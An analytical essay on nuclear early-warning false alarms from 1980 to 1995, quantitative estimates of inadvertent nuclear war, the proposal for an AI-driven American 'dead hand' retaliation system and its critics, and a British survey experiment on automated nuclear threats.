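*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, gives the fullest account of the alarms in June 1980. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. On 3 June a faulty chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

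SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later, then none, and after a while land-based missiles. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. At the time, NORAD had no way to see the data it was sending to other command posts.

Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew the alarm was false. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, apparently because the conference had already started the usual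 preparations.

Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again in tests.

Official reviews disagree about how serious this was. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' view has better support because they examined the decisions step by step, while the 1981 audit mainly covered computers and purchasing. Starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering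 an attack, but a Soviet officer might have noticed it and misread it.

SAC's duty officer was originally instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. This left so little to his judgement that a machine could have done it, and crews ran to their aircraft twice in four days as a result. After June 1980, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct reports from the sensors.

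### Petrov and the warning satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the control centre south of Moscow for Soviet warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered a satellite's sensors.

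In later interviews, Petrov said he had doubted the warning because he thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles and because he did not trust the satellite system, which was new. Radars later detected no missiles, but he had already made his report by then. He described the odds at the time as about even, so his decision was partly a guess. He was an engineer who only occasionally took this shift, and he thought a career officer might have passed the warning on as real.

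The alarm came soon after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. An American intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

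Petrov kept a false warning from reaching frightened leaders with an expert's endorsement, but the evidence does not establish that he prevented a nuclear war, as many people believe. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had confirmed the warning, it would have gone to the General Staff and then to the political leadership. On the timings that General Korobushin gave, the leaders could have waited for the radars, seen no missiles on them, and still had time to decide. Nobody outside Russia knows whether they would have waited, because no Soviet review of the incident is public.

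### A research rocket off Norway, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Its early flight looked to Russian radar operators like that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. A single missile could begin a larger attack if its warhead exploded at high altitude and blinded the radars. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

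The warning went up to President Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. Much of what the public knows about Yeltsin's part comes from Yeltsin himself, who said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have welcomed a story that drew attention away from it. There is no public evidence that anyone advised him to launch.

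In the other four cases, the equipment showed missiles that did not exist. This time there was a real rocket, so another sensor covering the same area would have detected it too.

### What a machine would have done

| Year | The warning | Grounds for judging it false | Launch on first warning? | Launch if a second sensor must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Missile-like echoes on one radar | No predicted impact points | Probably | No |
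| 1979 | Mass attack on NORAD's screens | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Yes | No |
| 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Sensors showed nothing; screens disagreed | Yes | No |
| 1983 | Five missiles, seen by satellite | Too few missiles; distrust of a new system | Yes, if five are enough | No |
| 1995 | One real rocket | It flew away from Russia | Yes, if one is enough | Possibly |

A designer could add more conditions. A rule that ignored small attacks would have screened out the false alarms of 1983 and 1995, but not the one in 1979, when the screens showed as large an attack as anyone could expect. A check on the rocket's course would have helped in 1995, if the machine had waited long enough to make it. Engineers can easily write such rules after an accident, but nobody had foreseen that the Moon would set off the 1960 alarm.

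The United States still relies on two kinds of sensor. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the American missile-warning rules of 2011, which state that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders can adjust how many false reports they get, but reducing the number makes the system more likely to miss a real attack or report it late. The rules require unambiguous warning for attacks on North America. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, they prioritise speed and allow more false reports. Nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles can reach each other's territory in minutes, would face the same choice between speed and fewer false reports, with their retaliatory forces at stake.

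### How much credit people deserve

Brown and the two senators concluded from the American alarms that people would catch the machines' mistakes. In 1979 and 1980, officers did this mostly by comparing their screens with the sensors, which a program could also have done. NORAD later installed automatic error checks and an alarm that sounds whenever the system transmits an attack warning. But a program makes only the comparisons its designers thought of, while the officers were willing to suspect the equipment itself. Petrov went further by rejecting a warning that was the only evidence he had.

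People also caused some of the danger. Before November 1979, NORAD officials had recommended a separate computer for testing, but their superiors refused it for lack of funds. Russian officials misplaced the Norwegian notice. In 1983 Soviet commanders mistook an airliner for a spy plane, and nobody in the chain of command stopped the pilot from firing. A person in charge of a launch can also act out of fear or haste.

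Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, doubts that the human safeguards were as good as officials believed. He argues that the military blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for organisational faults, and that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained about false alarms in 1979, describing a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond, starting a chain reaction. A defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American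 ones.

A crew that has seen dozens of false alarms has good reason to expect another, so it can also become too sceptical of warnings. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts after staff there had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

### Why crises are the dangerous time

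That expectation depends on how often attacks happen compared with false alarms. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, that the sensors always detect it, and that a serious false alarm comes once every two years. In an average year there are 0.001 real alarms and 0.5 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 0.2%

An officer who dismissed every alarm unseen would be right 499 times out of 500. Now suppose that the two countries are in a crisis, with a 5 per cent chance of an attack in the coming month. The monthly rate of false alarms is 0.5/12, or about 4.2 per cent, so the calculation becomes

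0.05 / (0.05 + 0.042) ≈ 55%

The screens look the same in both cases, and the equipment is equally reliable. A leader who applied the 50 per cent threshold worked out earlier for Perimeter would ignore the alarm in a normal year but launch in the crisis, even if the same faulty chip caused both alarms.

Independent evidence helps a great deal if, for example, radar confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms.

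| | Normal times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 0.2% | 55% |
| Radar also reports an attack | 17% | 99% |
| Radar reports nothing | 0.002% | 1.2% |

If the radar has had time to detect an attack and shows nothing, the alarm is almost certainly false, even in the crisis. A leader who has to decide before then has only the 55 per cent figure to go on. In normal times, even a confirmed alarm is probably false, which is a reason to wait for more evidence when nothing else suggests a war.

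The assumed rates are only for illustration, and the real rate of false alarms has at times been much higher. NORAD's system held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, according to Hart and Goldwater, and only two led to a threat assessment conference. But there were at least five of those conferences between June 1978 and June 1980:

- On 21 June 1978 a computer mistake in one radar system caused a seven-minute conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that this radar came late in the warning sequence, which made an attack very unlikely from the start.
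- On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. It reported the launch "with high confidence", according to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. He found the call "chilling", as National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) relates, and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.
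- On 9 November 1979 it was the test scenario.
- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from submarines in training, and the possible path of one included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.
- On 3 June 1980 it was the chip. (GAO also counts a conference on 6 June, but White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the incident stayed below that level.)

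At two and a half false alarms a year, an alarm in the hypothetical crisis would have about a 19 per cent chance of being real, instead of 55 per cent. Frequent false alarms therefore make any alarm less believable, but they also make a false alarm during a crisis more likely.

### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler made the best-known attempt to quantify this danger in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an outcome down into the events that must happen first. In this case, a false alarm must occur, each level of assessment must fail to dismiss it, and a leader must decide to launch in response. They treated false alarms and crises as random events with average rates. Because they did not know those rates exactly, they ran the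 calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

Their 90 per cent range was about 0.02 to 7 per cent a year if a mistaken launch could happen at any time, and about 0.001 to 5 per cent if it could happen only during a crisis. Both ranges are extremely wide. Under the first, the chance of getting through 30 years without such a war could be anywhere from 11 per cent (at 7 per cent a year) to over 99 per cent (at 0.02 per cent a year).

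Most of the uncertainty comes from how likely leaders are to launch on a false alarm, as a much simpler calculation shows. Suppose that a month-long crisis happens once every 20 years and that a serious false alarm happens once every two years, as before, which gives a chance of about 0.042 that one occurs during a given month. If leaders would launch on half of the false alarms that occur in a crisis, the annual risk is 1/20 × 0.042 × 0.5, or about 0.1 per cent. If they would launch on one in a hundred, it is 0.002 per cent. Historians can estimate how often crises and false alarms happen, but they cannot directly measure how likely a launch is, because there is no record of a leader launching nuclear missiles on a false alarm.

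The absence of a launch after any of the five conferences between 1978 and 1980 is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each had carried a 45 per cent chance of ending in a launch, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of getting through all five without one. Nobody thinks the risk was anywhere near that high, but that judgment rests on knowledge of the procedures, because five cases are too few to settle it. None of the five happened during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers, so they are also a poor guide to what leaders would do in one.

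The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a false alarm had started a full-scale nuclear war, there might be few people left to study it, so the record would show only alarms that did not lead to war, whether the risk had been low or high. Secrecy distorts the record further. The Soviet Union and Russia had two well-known serious alarms in the whole period, compared with five American ones in two years, and Soviet equipment is unlikely to have been that much better.

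## The proposal for an American automated retaliation system

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) that new Russian and Chinese weapons could soon leave a president too little time to order retaliation. They suggested that the United States might need its own dead hand, a system based on artificial intelligence that would order retaliation instead. Their 2024 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, gave a more detailed design.

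*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an early report on the proposal, summarized it as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. That fairly describes the last few minutes before a launch, but it leaves out what the president would do beforehand, which Lowther and McGiffin rely on most when they defend the idea.

### Why the president might run out of time

Lowther and McGiffin start with warning times, which fell from hours in the 1950s, when the Soviet threat came from bombers, to minutes in the missile age. American officials remained confident that a president could respond in time and expected this to deter the Soviet Union. If Russia or China came to think that an attack could land before the United States could react, a surprise attack would look less risky to them, even if they were wrong.

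Lowther and McGiffin worry about weapons that are fast, hard to detect, or both. They quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, and a Russian firm has marketed a cruise missile launcher that looks like a shipping container. An enemy might use such missiles first against American warning and communications systems, so the president would face the main attack with poor information or none.

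They considered three other remedies. The United States could prepare to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards, for instance by moving its land-based missiles onto trucks and trains. They accepted that this might deter an attack, but objected that many Americans would die, possibly including the country's leaders, and that the surviving forces and communications would be weaker. The United States could also strike first if it saw preparations for an attack, which they called contrary to American values. Thirdly, it could station missiles near Russia and China, so that their leaders felt the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. This would fail if either country refused to take part in arms control. Automation was their fourth option, and in 2019 they presented it cautiously, saying that artificial intelligence was "no panacea".

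Launching early would not prevent the deaths, so they are not a reason to prefer automation. The possible loss of the leadership and its communications is a more serious problem.

The time argument depends heavily on the weapon. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 km in six minutes, so the attacker would have to fire it from fairly close to its target. Gliders launched from Russia take about as long as ballistic missiles, and Poseidon, also on Lowther and McGiffin's list, could take days. Stealthy cruise missiles are a better example because they produce no large rocket plume for satellites to detect. But an automated system can't respond to missiles that its sensors have missed, so better sensors would have to come first.

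On Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack, a machine that waited for radar would order the launch only a few minutes before the president's deadline. This would have little benefit, because the missiles could leave their silos in time anyway. A machine would make a much larger difference if a submarine fired from near the coast and its missile arrived in 15 minutes. It could order a launch after the first assessment at minute 4, and the silos could be empty by minute 9. But to act that quickly, it might have to rely on satellites alone.

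### What the president would decide in advance

In the 2024 design, the president and advisers work through a wide range of possible first strikes in peacetime, soon after the election. The president chooses a response to each, and staff enter the choices into the system. In manual mode, the system processes warning data faster than present equipment and shows the president the stored response that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it detects the attack, picks the closest stored response and authorises the strike. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy.

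Lowther and McGiffin's system would fit the response to the attack, so a few incoming warheads would not necessarily trigger an all-out reply. Perimeter, by contrast, would launch all surviving missiles.

Their best argument is about the quality of the decision. They write that presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, so a president may first think seriously about the options during an actual attack, with less than ten minutes to choose and while moving to a bunker. A choice made calmly over several days beforehand could well be better. The automatic system might even reflect more human thought than a president who approves the only option offered after a 30-second briefing.

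But presidents could practise and choose responses in advance with the system in manual mode, or with no new software. The benefits of doing so are good reasons to prepare a president, but not to take away the president's final decision.

The president would also have to choose without knowing how the war had started. A real attack is unlikely to match any scenario exactly, so programmers would have to define how the software determined which scenario was closest. For example, a president might approve a small response to ten warheads aimed at missile silos and a very large one to 100 warheads aimed at cities. An attack with 30 warheads aimed at an air base on the edge of a city is not obviously closer to one scenario than the other. An officer who was unsure could ask someone, but the software would select a response without consulting anyone.

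Lowther and McGiffin admit that people may find it implausible that a president would choose nuclear responses in advance, but reply that nobody can know, because no president has had the option. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, expects leaders to refuse to give a computer this kind of authority, though he treats Perimeter as a counterexample.

### Why it might help to lose control

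The theory behind a dead hand predates the software. The threat of retaliation is useful before an attack, but carrying it out afterwards may be irrational. If a nuclear attack had already destroyed most American cities, retaliation would kill millions more people without bringing anyone back, so a president who cared only about the consequences might decide against it. An attacker who expected this would have less to fear.

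The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone in a conflict can gain by giving up the freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees this has to expect it to fight. Similarly, if nobody can call off retaliation, it no longer matters whether the president would want to go through with it. This works only if the enemy knows about the commitment and believes that nobody can undo it.

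Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War*, published the same year. He imagined a Doomsday Machine that could destroy all human life. A computer linked to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn opposed building it. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The machine did well on most of these criteria, but it was not controllable. Any deterrent can fail, and if this one did, nobody could stop it from killing everyone.

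Lowther and McGiffin's system would be far less destructive than Kahn's and would have an off switch. The switch makes the system safer but also weakens the commitment. In a crisis lasting weeks, an enemy might expect a frightened president to return the system to manual mode. The enemy might also suspect that the system was never on automatic, since it could not inspect the software. In a sudden attack the switch matters less, because the president may have no time to use it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, also see automation as a way for leaders to commit themselves in advance, and warn that the system could malfunction.

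Schelling described a second kind of threat that "leaves something to chance". Few would believe a leader who threatened to start a nuclear war deliberately over a distant dispute, but a leader can credibly raise the risk of one, for example by putting forces on alert. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together on a slope that steepens towards a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

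A machine built to commit a country to retaliation should fire after every attack and at no other time. An article in War on the Rocks on this theory notes that such a device would reduce ambiguity, because its response would depend on what the enemy did. A threat that leaves something to chance works partly because the enemy fears an accident, so a more reliable machine would be less frightening. A president who switched on a dead hand to win a territorial dispute would partly be making this kind of threat. Another article in War on the Rocks, on Schelling and AI, argues that faster decisions, less human involvement and disinformation already make chance matter more in crises, whether or not anyone wants them to.

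More certain retaliation does not always deter much better. Suppose that an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses D if it does. If q is the probability of retaliation, the attack makes sense only if

q < G / (G + D)

If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, any probability of retaliation (q) above 1 per cent is enough to deter it. An automated system that raised q from 90 to 99 per cent would then make no difference. In this model, automation matters mainly when an attacker thinks retaliation very unlikely, or when the attack is small and the attacker could bear the likely response. Real leaders don't calculate like this, and some may be more cautious at 99 per cent than at 90.

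### The break-even condition

Automation could prevent some wars and cause others. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack on the United States and *m* the yearly chance of a mistaken American launch, both without automation, and let *a′* and *m′* be the same chances with it. If both are small, automation lowers the chance of nuclear war only if

a − a′ > m′ − m

So the fall in the chance of attack must be larger than the rise in the chance of a mistaken launch. In this example, automation cuts the chance of attack from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year. The numbers are assumptions and leave out today's risk of a mistaken launch, which would be the same in every row.

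| | Attack, per year | Added mistaken launches, per year | Total, per year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Reliable machine | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 7.2% |
| Unreliable machine | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 13.9% |

The condition treats all nuclear wars as equally bad. A machine that mostly deterred small attacks but started all-out wars by mistake would have to prevent considerably more wars than it caused.

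Keeping the system in manual mode most of the time greatly strengthens the case for the proposal. Suppose the president uses automatic mode only during a month-long crisis once every 20 years, and serious false alarms occur every two years, as in the earlier calculation for human leaders. The annual chance of a mistaken launch in automatic mode would then be about 0.2 per cent multiplied by the share of false alarms that the machine misclassifies as attacks. If automation cut the annual chance of attack by 0.1 percentage points, the proposal would break even if the machine misclassified almost half of all false alarms. If it cut the chance by only 0.002 points, the machine could misclassify no more than about one in 100.

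The deterrent benefit could easily be that small. A dead hand might stop a leader who hoped to escape retaliation for a surprise attack, but it would do little to stop one who launched because of a false alarm or out of desperation while losing a conventional war. If false alarms and desperation made up nine-tenths of the 0.2 per cent, a system that deterred every planned surprise attack would remove only 0.02 percentage points. The system could also retaliate as designed against an unauthorised launch by a few Russian or Chinese officers and start a war that neither government wanted.

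Nobody knows how large either side of the inequality is. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and none has used them against another nuclear power. With a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the chance of 77 years without such an attack is about 86 per cent, and with a risk of 0.1 per cent it is about 93 per cent. Because the historical record is likely under either risk, nobody could use it to show that a machine had halved the risk.

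Engineers could at least test how often the machine makes mistakes. To be 95 per cent confident that it would mistake fewer than one false alarm in 100 for an attack, they would have to test it on about 300 realistic ones without a single failure. At the rate of American threat assessment conferences between 1978 and 1980, it would take 120 years to collect that many real cases. Simulating alarms would be quicker, but the designers would have to anticipate causes as unexpected as the Moon, which once set off the early-warning radar in Greenland.

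### Submarines already make retaliation likely

O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin within a month in *Whither Skynet?*, saying that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The strongest objection to the proposal is that American submarines would survive a surprise attack however quickly it arrived, so automation would probably do very little to reduce the chance of attack.

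Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, want the United States to answer new threats by strengthening its second strike and to promise explicitly never to build a dead hand. Horowitz (2026) extends to AI the earlier argument that less secure nuclear powers take more risks with automation. Former American officials similarly say in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, while Russia does.

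Lowther and McGiffin are right that an attack could kill the president and damage communications. That is a good reason to invest in communications that would survive an attack and in a clear line of succession. It does little to justify automating the decision to retaliate, because submarines can wait for a successor's order.

Their case would be much stronger if submarines became easy to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI able to locate submarines and mobile launchers reliably could make states doubt they could retaliate, and tempt them to strike first. He thinks automating launches as well would increase this temptation.

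### Training data and deception

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin themselves acknowledged that machine learning has no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from. They pointed out that AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go through repetition, which is impossible with nuclear war. In 2024 they responded to this problem by arguing that the existing warning system collects plenty of data, which could train algorithms for narrow tasks such as recognising the infrared signature of a long-range missile. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also emphasises the lack of training data.

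This is a good answer for recognizing a rocket launch, because countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites, which gives an algorithm real examples to learn from. It has no real examples of hundreds of missiles attacking at once, or of the unusual faults that can look like such an attack. Better recognition of rockets would not have prevented the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the sensors were working properly and the errors arose elsewhere.

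Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general AI and want separate tools with narrow functions, along with a fixed list of responses. They say that critics wrongly imagine Skynet, the computer that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. Fixed rules give answers that are easier to explain and reproduce than a neural network's, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). But in this design the rules would act on whatever the networks reported, so if a network mistook a reflection for an attack, the system would carry out the response the president had chosen for an attack.

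The main safeguard in the 2024 War on the Rocks design is that several different algorithms must agree before the system passes on their assessment. As with Perimeter's separate conditions, this protects well only if the errors are independent. If one false signal in 1,000 were convincing enough to fool every algorithm, adding more algorithms could not bring the combined error rate below one in 1,000. Algorithms that use the same sensor or training data are likely to share some mistakes. Depp and Scharre raise the idea of requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it if both used the same satellites.

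When the algorithms disagree, a person has to step in. This is sensible, but it leaves people with the most confusing cases after the machine has used some of the time. If the president cannot decide in six minutes now, an officer with only three will hardly do better.

An enemy could also try to deceive the system. To avoid retaliation, a country planning an attack might make it look smaller than it was, or design it to match a scenario with a mild response. A third party might fake an attack to start a war between two other countries. The AI Frontiers article describes AI's weak resistance to deliberate deception as a barrier to using it in this role. Shanahan adds that false or manipulated results could spread through connected systems, and the Air Force alone has more than 100 systems involved in nuclear command and control.

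### Room to change one's mind

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, thinks the idea of a dead hand rests on a misunderstanding of deterrence, as he wrote in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, 2026). According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he draws on Schelling and another early nuclear strategist, Bernard Brodie, to argue that deterrence requires time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. Orlando believes that doubt, fear and caution have kept false alarms from turning into wars, even though they may make a person less certain to carry out a threat. He would let AI help with intelligence and data analysis, but not with the decision to launch.

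Lowther and McGiffin could answer that their system allows communication. The president would announce the switch to automatic mode, and they hope the enemy would then hold back and the crisis would ease. The announcement would give the enemy time to reconsider an attack, but the president would still have no time to reconsider a false warning, which is Orlando's main concern.

Orlando's historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He says that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch in 1983, but nobody outside Russia knows that. He also concedes that some nuclear powers may eventually let AI decide, since nobody could be sure that every country was obeying a ban, and he thinks the mere suspicion of this would make attackers more careful. If he is right, a country could get some of the deterrent benefit without building an automated system.

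The senior American officers who have spoken publicly about automated retaliation want people to stay in control. Shanahan insisted on human control over nuclear weapons in 2019, when he was running the AI centre, and wrote in 2025 that the decision to launch must remain "a distinctly human responsibility". He considers automated launch one of the gravest risks, but relatively easy to prohibit because people understand it well. He thinks it will be harder to notice when AI elsewhere in the military influences what a president believes is happening.

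General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also said that his command would use AI to speed up decisions, which is close to Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode. He seems to reject their automatic mode, but Lowther and McGiffin could argue that it meets his standard, because a president would have chosen every response and turned the system on.

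## A survey experiment on automated nuclear threats

Lowther and McGiffin want a machine that would deter an attack on the United States, but a country that had started a war might want one too. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) gave British members of parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and announces that a computer will fire a nuclear weapon if NATO comes to Estonia's defence. They tested whether people would find the threat more believable, and give way more readily, if a computer controlled the launch.

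A launch in this scenario would not be retaliation as defined earlier, because NATO would have used only conventional weapons. Russia would be using nuclear weapons first, and missiles and aircraft, rather than nuclear explosions, would trigger the machine.

### Why an aggressor might want a machine

Coercion means using threats to make another state do something, or stop it from doing something. Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons are useful for coercion. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, the best-known sceptics, found little evidence that nuclear threats help a state except in self-defence. A government that used a nuclear weapon to keep conquered land would risk losing its own cities, so its enemies can reasonably assume that a threat to do so is a bluff. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India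 accept the loss of territory, but India fought back.

Schwartz and Horowitz hypothesize that automation could make such a threat believable by tying the leader's hands, which is the same theory of commitment that supports a dead hand. They compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. An officer with delegated authority might hold back because of the consequences, but a computer would do so only if someone had programmed it to.

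They registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected an automated nuclear threat, compared with an ordinary one, to make people think a launch was more likely, be more willing to back down, and expect more accidents. They also expected it to harm the aggressor by increasing support in the threatened country for military spending and for keeping its own nuclear weapons.

### What the respondents read

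The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which the other NATO members have promised to defend. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper with fuller results, all respondents first read a vague warning from Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. After answering questions about it, they read a second version, in which Putin says that if NATO does so, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.

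In the first study, half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that he had announced a completely automated response, in which a computer would decide instead of him. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, intelligence also confirmed that the system was switched on.

The first study surveyed 800 British adults, recruited through the survey platform Prolific in September 2023. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people. It dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might well have an override, and this made the two versions more alike. The third study used this milder wording with 117 MPs, surveyed by the polling company YouGov in October 2024. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

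The survey measured the threat's credibility by asking respondents to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. It then measured the threat's effectiveness by asking how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining the strikes, on a seven-point scale. Respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO held back.

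### Results

The table shows the difference automation made compared with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's personal control. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if automation had no effect.

| | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | Up 12.3 points (p < 0.001) | Significantly higher | 38.5% to 39.1%, not significant |
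| Willingness to back down | Higher (p < 0.05) | Higher, not significant | 9 points fewer support strikes (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Significantly higher | 26.3% to 28.2%, not significant |

The experiment did not find the predicted drawbacks for the aggressor. Automation made no significant difference to how threatening people found Russia, or to public views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is because any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed those opinions close to their limits.

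In their article of August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the main effects as "over 13" for the public and nine for MPs. Both figures are in percentage points, but they measure different things. The public figure is a rise in the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use, and the MPs' figure is a fall in the share who would support strikes. (The paper gives 12.3 points for the public's estimate and uses "over thirteen" for accidents, so the article's figure may be a mix-up or come from another estimate.) Changes can look much larger in relative terms. The share of the public "strongly opposed" to strikes rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, which is nine points but an increase of more than four-fifths. Yet overall support for strikes was between 42 and 47 per cent in both groups, so part of the rise must have come from people who would otherwise have been neutral or mildly opposed.

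The p-values imply rough 95 per cent confidence intervals. For the public's estimate of nuclear use, the interval is no wider than about 5 to 20 points. For the MPs' nine-point effect, it runs from about 1 to 17 points, so the true effect could be large or barely noticeable.

The MPs' result also depends on the measure. On the full seven-point scale, automation shifted their answers by only 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04 in the 2025 version. That version appears to use one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. This would explain why it reports 0.01 for the nine-point result while the published paper reports 0.02. If so, the two-sided p-value for the full scale is about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

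Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit, which does not require automation. Among the public in 2023, support for strikes was 54 per cent after the vague warning and 45 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Among MPs, replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat under Putin's control shifted responses by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, about twice the additional shift from automating the threat.

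### Credibility or fear of error

In the 2023 study, Schwartz and Horowitz found that credibility accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Fear of a mistake is a likely explanation for some of the rest. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of an accident could itself push a country to back down. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024), an American survey experiment, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on how prone to error people think these weapons are compared with human-operated ones.

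But backing down should appeal only if it makes a nuclear strike less likely. Let p₁ be the chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO strikes, and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. The extra risk from defending Estonia is

p₁ − p₀

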